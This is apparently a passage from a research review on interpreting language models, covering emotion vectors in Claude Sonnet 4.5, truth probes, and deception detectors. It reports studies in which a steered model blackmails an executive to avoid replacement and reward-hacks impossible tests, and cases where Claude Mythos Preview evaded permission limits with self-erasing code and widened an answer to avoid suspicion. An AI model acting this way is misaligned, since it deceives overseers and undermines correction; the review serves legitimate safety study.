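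These results weaken any argument that an explanation must be correct because interventions confirmed it. They weaken it less when researchers allow only simple matching rules and test many different interventions, because each restriction and new test can eliminate rival explanations. The Dead Salmons paper recommends both. It is an open question whether this leaves a single explanation for a large language model, since nobody can search such a model exhaustively.

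### The case for intervening

Millière and Buckner accept that interventions can create illusions, but they argue that well-designed ones test hypotheses in a way that probes can't. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, yet probes could decode from its activations which squares held which pieces. When the team altered the activations to change a piece on this internal board, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

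General disruption is unlikely to explain the result. The rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal, become illegal or stay the same after a piece changes, and a random change to the activations would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Millière and Buckner also describe a grammar experiment in which researchers altered BERT's information about whether a word was inside a relative clause. A change in one direction should have caused more subject-verb agreement errors, and a change in the other direction should have caused fewer. Confirming both predictions would be stronger evidence that the model uses this information than finding that an ablation made the model worse.

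Othello-GPT also shows that an intervention can work even when the label behind it is slightly wrong. Li's team labelled the pieces black and white, and needed a non-linear probe to read them well. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was enough, and simple additions to the activations could change the network's representation of the board. "Black" and "mine" refer to the same pieces whenever it is black's turn, so the earlier edits could succeed without showing which label was better.

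Nanda's team could tell the labels apart because the players take turns and the rules are exact. Labels such as "fear" and "deception" have no exact rules, so researchers have to write down in advance what each label predicts. For example, "fear" and "caution" both predict that a steered model will avoid a risky investment. To separate them, a researcher needs a situation where they predict different choices, such as one where a frightened person would run and a careful person would stay put.

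## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can test an emotion label in several ways and see whether the results agree, as Sofroniew and colleagues did at Anthropic in April 2026. They built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, tracked them through thousands of conversations, and used them to steer the model in tests where it could blackmail someone or cheat. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. The term leaves open whether the model feels anything.

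The team had reason to expect such representations, because a model can predict text better if it represents emotions. An angry customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. The model may then use the same knowledge when it plays the assistant.

### Building the vectors

The method has four steps:

1. Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character who feels a given emotion. With 171 emotions, 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination, this makes 205,200 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
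2. The team fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They recorded the model's activations on dialogues without emotional content, found the main directions along which these varied (enough to cover half the variance), and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

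The main results look similar without the fourth step. Most of the measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The third step removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction. Every emotion had the same 100 topics, so the topics should cancel out as well, but the characters' circumstances remain because they differ from emotion to emotion. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In a story for "desperate", a man whose rent cheque has bounced is selling his belongings when he notices the ring. In a story for "happy", a man who has been whistling all morning finds it and buys it. The "desperate" vector could therefore represent desperation, being short of money and options, or both.

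### How much comes from vocabulary

In the first checks, which used large collections of ordinary documents, each vector was most active on passages that fitted its label. The vectors were also active on messages that implied an emotion without naming it. For example, the "guilty" vector was active when a user had forgotten a parent's birthday, and the "afraid" vector was active when a user heard someone breaking in.

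However, a much simpler method passes similar checks. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the language model with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which ignores word order and uses no neural network to read the story. Anthropic had not released its stories, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a smaller model had written from the same instructions.

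| Method | Stories matched to the right emotion |
|---|---|
| Directions built from other stories | 41–51% |
| Direction for the emotion word alone | 28–33% |
| Always choosing the most common emotion | 11% |

A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife contains many words that often appear near "desperate" in other texts, even if the word itself is banned from the story. Decoding an unnamed emotion is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the scene. Barenholtz did not run Claude on the same stories, so the comparison doesn't show how much Claude adds to these word associations.

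Sofroniew's team had a better test, in which only the dose changes. A user writes that they have just taken a given number of milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rises to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the model's reply, and "calm" becomes less active. In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for more. Early layers respond in much the same way to 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in later layers "terrified" is more active for the larger dose. Averaged word vectors can't explain this, as Barenholtz acknowledges, because the model has to combine the number with information it has learned about the drug.

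### Emotions and stated preferences

The team also tested whether the vectors predict which activities the model says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping with fraud, and had the model choose between every possible pair. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An activity's rating correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about that activity, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector.

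These correlations are strong, with some clear exceptions. Admitting uncertainty was the highest-rated activity but hardly activated the "blissful" vector. Working on "something you find genuinely boring" activated it about six times as much, yet ranked near the bottom third of the list.

Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest effects.

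The steering was strong, though. At strength 0.5, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer. In an example from the appendix, the model was asked to describe helping someone defraud elderly people. Under "blissful" steering at this strength, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. At 0.3, it still mentioned the fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from the model misreading the options. The blackmail and cheating experiments used much weaker steering, at most 0.1.

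### Whose emotion a vector tracks

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the words being read or written, whereas a measure of Claude's mood should change slowly over a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with messages that should provoke a different emotion from the one the user expresses, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. Vector activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with activity just before the reply. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone well (correlation of 0.87).

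The emotion also doesn't necessarily belong to Claude, even when Claude is writing. The "guilty" vector was active while Claude wrote a monologue for a fictional AI with secret goals. The "afraid" vector was active while it listed the dangers of mixing cocaine and alcohol, and the "desperate" vector was active while it urged a suicidal user to call a helpline.

The model represents which person has which emotion. If a text describes one person as calm and another as angry, a later reference to one of them, such as "her", reactivates the vector for that person's emotion in the later layers. To study this in conversation, the team generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. For each speaker's turns, they then built separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion.

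The vectors fell into two groups, one representing the current speaker's emotion and the other representing the other speaker's emotion. The two groups point in nearly unrelated directions. The same pattern appeared when the team renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither group is specific to Claude or to the user. The original story vectors resemble the first group more.

Steering with the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors had different effects. When the present-speaker fear vector was added, the model responded to "Hi, Claude." by writing that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker fear vector, it told the user, "You're safe." Adding the other-speaker anger vector produced an apology. A researcher who labelled both versions only by emotion would miss this difference.

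### The search for a lasting emotion

A person who has just had terrible news usually stays sad while talking about something else. The team looked for a similar lasting state in the model by training a probe to identify a speaker's emotion even when the speaker's words didn't express it. They used five kinds of text, each starting with a description of the speaker's situation. There were 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

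| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story about characters with another emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training texts. When they ran it on ordinary documents, its activity was very low, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. Without this check, the table would look like good evidence for a hidden emotional state.

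The held-out examples came from the same templates as the training examples, and the opening descriptions usually named the speaker's emotion. A language model can carry information about a word from the start of a text into its later activations, so the probe could plausibly have detected the opening description of the speaker.

The failed search doesn't rule out a lasting state. The model might represent one in a form that a linear probe can't read. It might also retrieve a character's emotion from the earlier text whenever it becomes relevant, so nothing would need to stay active in between. The team suggests that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a network that can use its whole context at every step. This is reasonable, but it also means that a steady emotional tone in Claude's replies isn't evidence of a steady underlying state.

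In a related experiment, the team built vectors from dialogues in which someone hides an emotion, expecting the vectors to represent the hidden emotion. But the "anger" vector was active on statements such as "I am not angry", and when the team steered a frightened character with the corresponding fear vector, he replied, "I'm not afraid of anything." The team therefore renamed these "emotion deflection" vectors. The anger version was active while the model drafted a politely worded blackmail email, and someone relying on the original label could have mistaken this for suppressed rage.

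### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a company. It learns that a new system will replace it in seven minutes, and that Kyle, the only person who can stop this, is having an affair. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

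In the cheating test, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests that are impossible to pass legitimately. One task asks for a function that adds up a long list of numbers faster than Python can. All the test lists rise in equal steps, so a formula gives the right totals. The model can check the first few numbers, apply the formula and pass, although the function will give wrong answers for other lists. Researchers call passing the tests this way reward hacking.

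At a steering strength of 0.05, the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the adding task were:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65 to 10 per cent. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The rise in the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent is almost six standard errors if each rate comes from 50 runs, as in a related comparison in the study.

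Other vectors had less straightforward effects. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotion in general can't be driving it. A little anger increased blackmail. Strong anger lowered the rate, but the behaviour was no better, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then justified its threats with few of its usual moral doubts. In a separate test, "calm" had the drawback of making the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

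The model's writing didn't always show the emotion. When the team steered away from "calm", the model cheated while writing things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they steered towards "desperate", it cheated just as often on the adding task, but its reasoning looked methodical.

Sofroniew and colleagues report no control experiment with random vectors of the same length. Some of their other comparisons partly make up for this. Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, whereas a vector that merely disrupted the model would probably shift behaviour the same way in both cases. Different emotions also had different effects, and the deflection vectors barely changed the blackmail rate. But these comparisons don't show how much the rate would change under, say, 100 random vectors. Some of those might also have opposite effects when added and subtracted, because they happen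 to overlap with a direction that affects blackmail.

The team accepts that the stories are artificial, that their details may have affected the vectors, and that the experiments may have missed representations specific to the assistant. The team also says that emotion is only one of many influences on blackmail and reward hacking.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may reflect the model's representations of situations rather than emotions. These representations would cover features such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotion words would partly overlap with them. Steering towards "desperate" would then work because it makes the model continue as if it had run out of options.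 LeDoux objected to the amygdala's "fear" label on similar grounds.

Some evidence in the original study supports this reading. The pawn-shop stories differ in their circumstances as well as their emotions. In the second Tylenol example, the "terrified" vector becomes active even though the user feels great. Sofroniew's team attributes this to the model's assessment of the situation.

Peiris also draws evidence from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when it doubted that the trick would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd when nothing has been achieved, and thinks the vectors were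 tracking the change from being stuck to presenting finished work. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded, so the same sequence would be expected if the vectors were tracking satisfaction. The episode therefore doesn't favor either reading.

Steering with positive emotions made the model take destructive actions more often while carrying out tasks, and steering with negative emotions made it take them less often by leading it to stop and think. A direction for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect as one for "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both directions put the model in a situation that calls for care. The paper also describes a conflict between this finding and the reward hacking results, since negative emotion seems to prevent harm in one case and precede it in the other.

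The conflict exists only if all negative emotions should have the same effect. They don't in people, and they didn't in Sonnet 4.5, where the "sad" vector reduced blackmail and the "desperate" vector increased it. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that a theory can't be tested if its proponents can pick a different emotion to explain each result. The objection is fair, but it also applies to a theory whose proponents can pick a different situation to explain each result. To test either theory, its proponents would have to make their predictions before seeing the data.

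Peiris also argues that a model driven by desperation should sound desperate, which it didn't when it cheated on the adding task. This isn't a strong objection, because a person can do something desperate and write about it calmly. In the published results, steering with desperation sharply increased reward hacking while the tone stayed much the same, but Peiris's paper says that steering changed the model's tone and not its behaviour.

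Two cases in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing may be the most important for safety. In one, it got around limits on its permissions with code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, it deliberately widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion, and with a tool that describes activations in sentences. The system card gives no emotion vector results for them.

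Peiris proposes three tests that Anthropic could run on material it already has:

- Measure the emotion vectors during the two concealment episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would miss this kind of behaviour.
- Compare the directions of the concealment features with those of the emotion vectors. The system card does this for a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", and even the ten closest emotion vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with it.
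- Check whether features linked to reward hacking become active before "desperate" does or at the same time. Peiris would take either result as a sign that desperation accompanies the cheating without causing it.

The first test would be very useful to anyone who wants to monitor models, but a null result wouldn't show that emotion plays no part in reward hacking or blackmail. The third test is less decisive than Peiris suggests. If a hopeless situation makes a model desperate and desperation makes it cheat, features for the situation should come first even if the emotional interpretation is correct.

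A better test would separate the two explanations when building the vectors. Researchers could write stories in which calm people face eviction and desperate people face trivial setbacks, then use them to build one vector for having few options and another for desperation. They could steer with each while holding the other constant. If only the few-options vector increased reward hacking, Peiris's reading would be much more likely.

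The existing steering results are mixed on whether the "desperate" vector represents only an emotion or also a situation. When asked "What just happened?" under strong "desperate" steering, the model replied that it could see only the user's message. If the vector meant "you are trapped", the model might have described a predicament instead. But when the model completed "He feels" under steering with the same vector, it described a situation as well as an emotion, writing about a man who was begging and had called someone 58 times.

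### The same vectors in other models

Several outside groups have tried similar methods on open models. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models, the smallest of which was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. A separate program that classifies emotions in text detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. In one GPT-2 example, doubling the strength of "calm" steering reduced the probability the classifier assigned to anger from 0.95 to 0.04. Emotion vectors can therefore change what a model writes even if it is small and wasn't trained as an assistant.

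Jeong also found that opposite emotions never had opposite vectors. In Claude, joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity, while the lowest figure for "happy" and "sad" in the smaller models was 0.32. Jeong treats this as a difference between small and large models, but much of it may come from how the vectors were calculated. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, whereas Anthropic's team subtracted the average across emotions. If "happy" is (2, 1) and "sad" is (2, −1) relative to neutral text, their similarity is 0.6, because both include the 2 that comes from being emotional at all. Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. Subtracting the average guarantees this only when there are two emotions, but with 171 it still removes the part they share.

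In Sonnet 4.5, the main direction of variation among the emotion vectors matches human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (a correlation of 0.81), and the next matches ratings of intensity (0.66). Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a similar arrangement in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. They shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to estimate how well the models would match human ratings by chance. The real match was significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. These results strengthen the evidence for the pattern but provide little evidence about what the models do with it. Sofroniew's team expected even the emotion words alone to produce a similar arrangement.

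*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the control that the Anthropic study lacks. The researchers built vectors for six emotions, from stories and from pictures, in three models that read both text and images. Adding an emotion's vector while a model processed an image of a face made the model much more likely to name that emotion and less likely to name the others. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. In one model, steering changed the answer about the person's emotion in 47 per cent of photographs, but the answer about the person's gender in only 2 per cent.

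Vectors built from stories also worked on faces, even though they pointed in rather different directions from the vectors built from pictures. Vocabulary can't easily explain this, since a photograph contains no words. Removing the emotion vectors made the models worse at recognising emotions than removing the same number of random directions did, so the models seem to use these vectors in normal operation. But this test measured how well the models recognised emotions in people's faces, so it can't replace the missing control for blackmail, where the question is what the model itself does.

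### What the label "desperate" can claim

The topic claim, that a passage has to do with desperation, has the best support. Word associations explain part of the evidence, but not the response to a changed Tylenol dose or the effect of story vectors on photographs. If Peiris is right, the label should be "running out of options" rather than "desperation", but that is still a claim about the passage.

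The attribution claim also has good support, provided that researchers read the text to identify the character rather than relying on the vector alone. A high "desperate" reading during Claude's turn may concern Claude's character, someone in a story it is writing or the user it is trying to help. In the blackmail test, the reading was high while Alex counted the minutes before its replacement, so attributing desperation to Alex is reasonable. The reading had also been high earlier, when the model read Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret.

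Whether the steering experiments support the state claim depends on what "state" means. They support a modest version, in which a representation of desperation, or of a desperate situation, is temporarily active and makes the model act more as a desperate character would. They don't show that the model has a lasting emotion or feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the strongest current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

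Even the modest version goes from the vector to the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues also suggest treating a spike in desperation or panic as an early warning of misbehaviour, which would be a reverse inference. Its strength depends on how often such spikes occur in harmless conversations. The study doesn't give this figure, but its examples include a spike when the model was running low on its token budget during a coding job, and another when it was trying to persuade someone in crisis to get help.

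## Labels of belief, deception and motive

Labels such as "believes", "deceives" and "wants power" imply more than an emotion label does. A belief is about something specific and guides what the believer does. A deceiver believes one thing and tries to make someone else believe another, so nobody can tell whether a model is deceiving a user without some idea of what the model believes. Researchers who look for deception inside models therefore often start by asking which statements a model treats as true.

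### How to build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built truth probes for four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The method is much the same as in earlier studies:

1. Collect simple statements, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Feed each statement to the model and record one layer's activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement.
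3. Subtract the average activation and train a linear classifier on 70 per cent of the statements. It learns a direction and takes a reading z along it. The probability that the statement is true is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a reading of 0 gives 0.5 and a reading of 2 gives 0.88.
4. Test the classifier on the other 30 per cent.

The learned direction is called a truth direction. For statements about cities, the probes on Llama were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32.

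*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a network trained only to predict text might represent truth. In its simplified one-layer model, each training sequence makes two factual claims, which are either both correct or both random. A network that detects an error in the first claim should be less confident about the second, and the model developed a truth direction that adjusted its confidence in this way. Such a direction would represent how reliable the current text is, which isn't quite the same as what the model believes.

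### A method that found Alice's opinion

People can label only the statements whose truth they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to avoid this limit with a method called contrast-consistent search. It gives the model a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe turns the two sets of activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training then minimises this quantity, added up over all the questions:

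[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second part penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to every answer. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both requirements.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the conditions that contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses to find truth. In CCS, a probe gives each question two probabilities, p⁺ that "yes" is correct and p⁻ that "no" is correct. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Shed" and half with "Banana". A probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every "Shed" question, and do the reverse for every "Banana" question. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero, although the probe's output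 doesn't depend on which answer is true.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team tested whether training would find them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Depending on their random starting values, many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

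In a more realistic version, the text included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's opinion chosen at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The result therefore supported an attribution claim, about what a character thought, rather than the state claim the researchers were looking for, about what the model knew. Simpler unsupervised methods failed in the same way, so Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all these methods pick up whatever property is most prominent in the activations.

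Labelled examples would prevent this particular mistake, because Alice is wrong about half the reviews. But labels can rule out a rival property only if it sometimes differs from truth in the training examples.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to be called a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

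| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | Sentences with the same meaning get the same result, and a sentence and its negation get opposite results |
| Uniformity | The representation works in the same way across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write |

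The probe that Poulis's team trained on statements about cities clearly meets the condition of accuracy. Word choice is unlikely to explain this kind of result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that predicting truth from wording alone did little better than chance on most of the datasets behind an influential set of truth probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that anyone can easily check online, so a probe that detected wide acceptance instead of truth would get the same score.

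The probe's coherence depends on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues tested it on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between layers 4 and 10, the score on negated statements was close to 0, so the probe ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. It may have been detecting whether the city and the country belong together, which is a sign of truth only when the sentence doesn't contain "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

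A probe can fail in this way on other pairs of opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* reviews results from Marks and Tegmark, who trained a probe for a 13-billion-parameter model on statements that one number is larger than another. The probe was right only 7 per cent of the time on statements that one number is smaller than another, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the larger number came first. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55 per cent of the time.

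The evidence on uniformity is mixed. A probe trained on both kinds of number comparison was 97 per cent accurate on Spanish–English translations, where predictions from wording alone were 49 per cent accurate. The cities probe also worked on statements that combined two facts, but it did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a particular country. The activations still contained some of the relevant information, since a probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82 on those lists, compared with 0.57 for a probe trained on two-city lists.

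The direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Asking someone whether Paris is in France doesn't change their belief that it is, although it might change how their brain represents that belief. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a representation could still count as uniform if its location changed, provided researchers had a theory of where to find it. The results are evidence against a single direction for belief, but not against beliefs in general.

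To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers must change it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk, then pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation as a belief. Poulis and colleagues did not study their models' output, so they have not shown that the cities probe passes this test.

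A truth direction that works across more domains may even have less effect on what a model does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that models have both general truth directions and domain-specific ones. The general directions detected truth well across domains, but the specific ones were better for changing the model's behavior. One explanation in the paper is that a general direction is only a sum of specific ones, which the model uses separately. If so, the probe that works in the most domains would measure a sum that the model never uses.

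The cities probe therefore provides good evidence of whether the model treats a simple factual sentence as correct, but much weaker evidence of what a model believes when it plays a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which examined models that took on the outlook of an earlier era, warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This matters because the false beliefs of an era usually sound plausible. A second probe separated falsehoods that people of the time believed from those they did not. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the activations carried separate information about what was true and what people of that era would have believed.

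### Probes for strategic deception

In early 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. For one set of training examples, they instructed the model to be honest or deceptive. Another set used simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probes separated deceptive answers from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers.

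The team still did not consider this a robust defence. These rates are close to those of the imaginary probe with a Bayes factor of 95, which produced mostly false alarms when deception was rare. The 1 per cent figure also comes from chats unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag honest text about deception, such as a summary of a detective novel.

Later that year, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda raised a more basic objection. They argued that researchers don't yet have enough answers that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to measure how well a detector works. These labels are hard to assign because they depend on what the model believed and intended. Suppose a model trades on a tip and tells its manager that it relied on market analysis. It may remember the tip and want to hide it. It may be continuing the story as a typical dishonest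 trader would, with no aim of its own. Or it may have lost track of why it made the trade. The model says the same false thing in each case, but only the first is clearly strategic deception.

Researchers can sometimes get independent evidence of what a model believes. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked models whether they had knowledge that their training discourages them from admitting, such as how people fabricate academic papers. One test used only the questions on which a model said that large language models have the knowledge but that it doesn't. A model that gives both answers probably knows that the second is false. On these questions, a logistic regression classifier trained to detect the true answer classified the denials as false. Two other kinds of truth classifier missed the untruthful denials, so the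 choice of classifier matters even when there is good evidence of what the model believes.

This test still leaves the intention open. A model may deny having the knowledge because training has given it a habit of refusing such questions, not because it is trying to make the user believe anything. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes for sabotage and deception, gives an example that includes evidence of intention. The model's written reasoning refers to an instruction to recognise that it treats certain users more favourably and then to deny this convincingly. Its answer assures the user that its feedback is balanced. The reasoning provides evidence of both what the model represents as true and what it is trying to do, but only because someone had told it to lie. Probes would be most useful when a model deceives someone without being told to and leaves no written trace, but researchers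 find those cases hardest to label.

A probe trained on one kind of lie may also miss another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that training a text predictor to be an assistant reorganises how the model represents truthfulness. Sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, becomes more distinct from other kinds of untruth. A high detection rate for instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect sycophantic ones.

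### Turning down "deception" and hearing claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) use deception labels in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked about any direct experience, and most of the models described one in every trial. With other prompts, all but one of the models almost always denied having any.

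They then steered Llama 3.3 70B using sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial, they chose two to four of these features at random, turned them all up or all down, and asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96 per cent of trials with the features turned down and 16 per cent with them turned up. If the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, more role-play should have produced more such claims.

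The interpretation that Berg and colleagues suggest has three steps:

1. Turning down features labelled "deception" and "role-play" makes the model claim experience more often.
2. Turning down the same features makes its answers to factual questions more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the average score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.
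3. So the features may affect honesty in general, and the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

They don't conclude that the model is conscious, but even their weaker conclusion depends heavily on the labels. The features may represent deception only as a topic, in which case turning them up could add falsehoods without any attempt to mislead. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may also come from ignorance. Even with the features turned down, the score was below 0.5, so an answer given in that condition isn't especially likely to be true. The published comparison is between features turned up and features turned down, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from answers getting worse when the features are turned up.

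"Turning down" a feature is also ambiguous. A feature that is already inactive can't become less active, and subtracting its direction anyway may push the activations outside their normal range. The altered model may not be a more honest version of the usual one.

Kaiser and Enderby suggest instead that the steering changes what the model believes about itself. A model that has come to represent itself as conscious would say so sincerely, and its earlier denials would have been sincere too. Both explanations predict more claims of consciousness when the features are turned down, so the result gives little reason to prefer either.

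Steering can also make models more willing to agree with strange claims. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) steered a model with hundreds of concepts and asked whether it had hands, felt touch or could see the user's face. It found some general tendency to say yes, which depended on how plausible the claim was. This tendency can't fully explain the results for Llama, because steering in the opposite direction made claims of experience rarer. Neither direction produced such claims after the control prompts, one of which asked for ideas about consciousness.

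Companies often train models to deny being conscious, so turning the features down might just weaken the effect of that training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering had little effect on how models responded to requests for violent, sexual or other discouraged content. This makes a general loss of restraint unlikely, but the steering could still weaken trained denials of consciousness without weakening other restraints. They acknowledge that they can't rule out some interference with training. They add that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not reveal the imitation.

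Kaiser and Enderby tested whether the denials are untruthful. They trained classifiers on questions with known answers, including examples in which the model was told to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They then asked the model about experience in humans and in itself. For Qwen3-32B, the model's average probability of "yes" was 0.97 for humans and 0.12 for itself. The logistic regression classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07, so it gave no sign that the denials were lies.

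They also tried a prompt similar to the one about focusing on focus, with these results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| | Usual prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model's "yes" about itself | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's "yes" about the model | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Model's "yes" about humans | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Classifier's "yes" about humans | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The first two rows suggest that the extra claims of experience are the less truthful answers, the opposite of what Berg's team proposed. But the prompt also greatly lowered both the model's and the classifier's confidence that humans have experiences, so the classifier may not be reliable in this condition. Most of the extra claims also come from a few questions.

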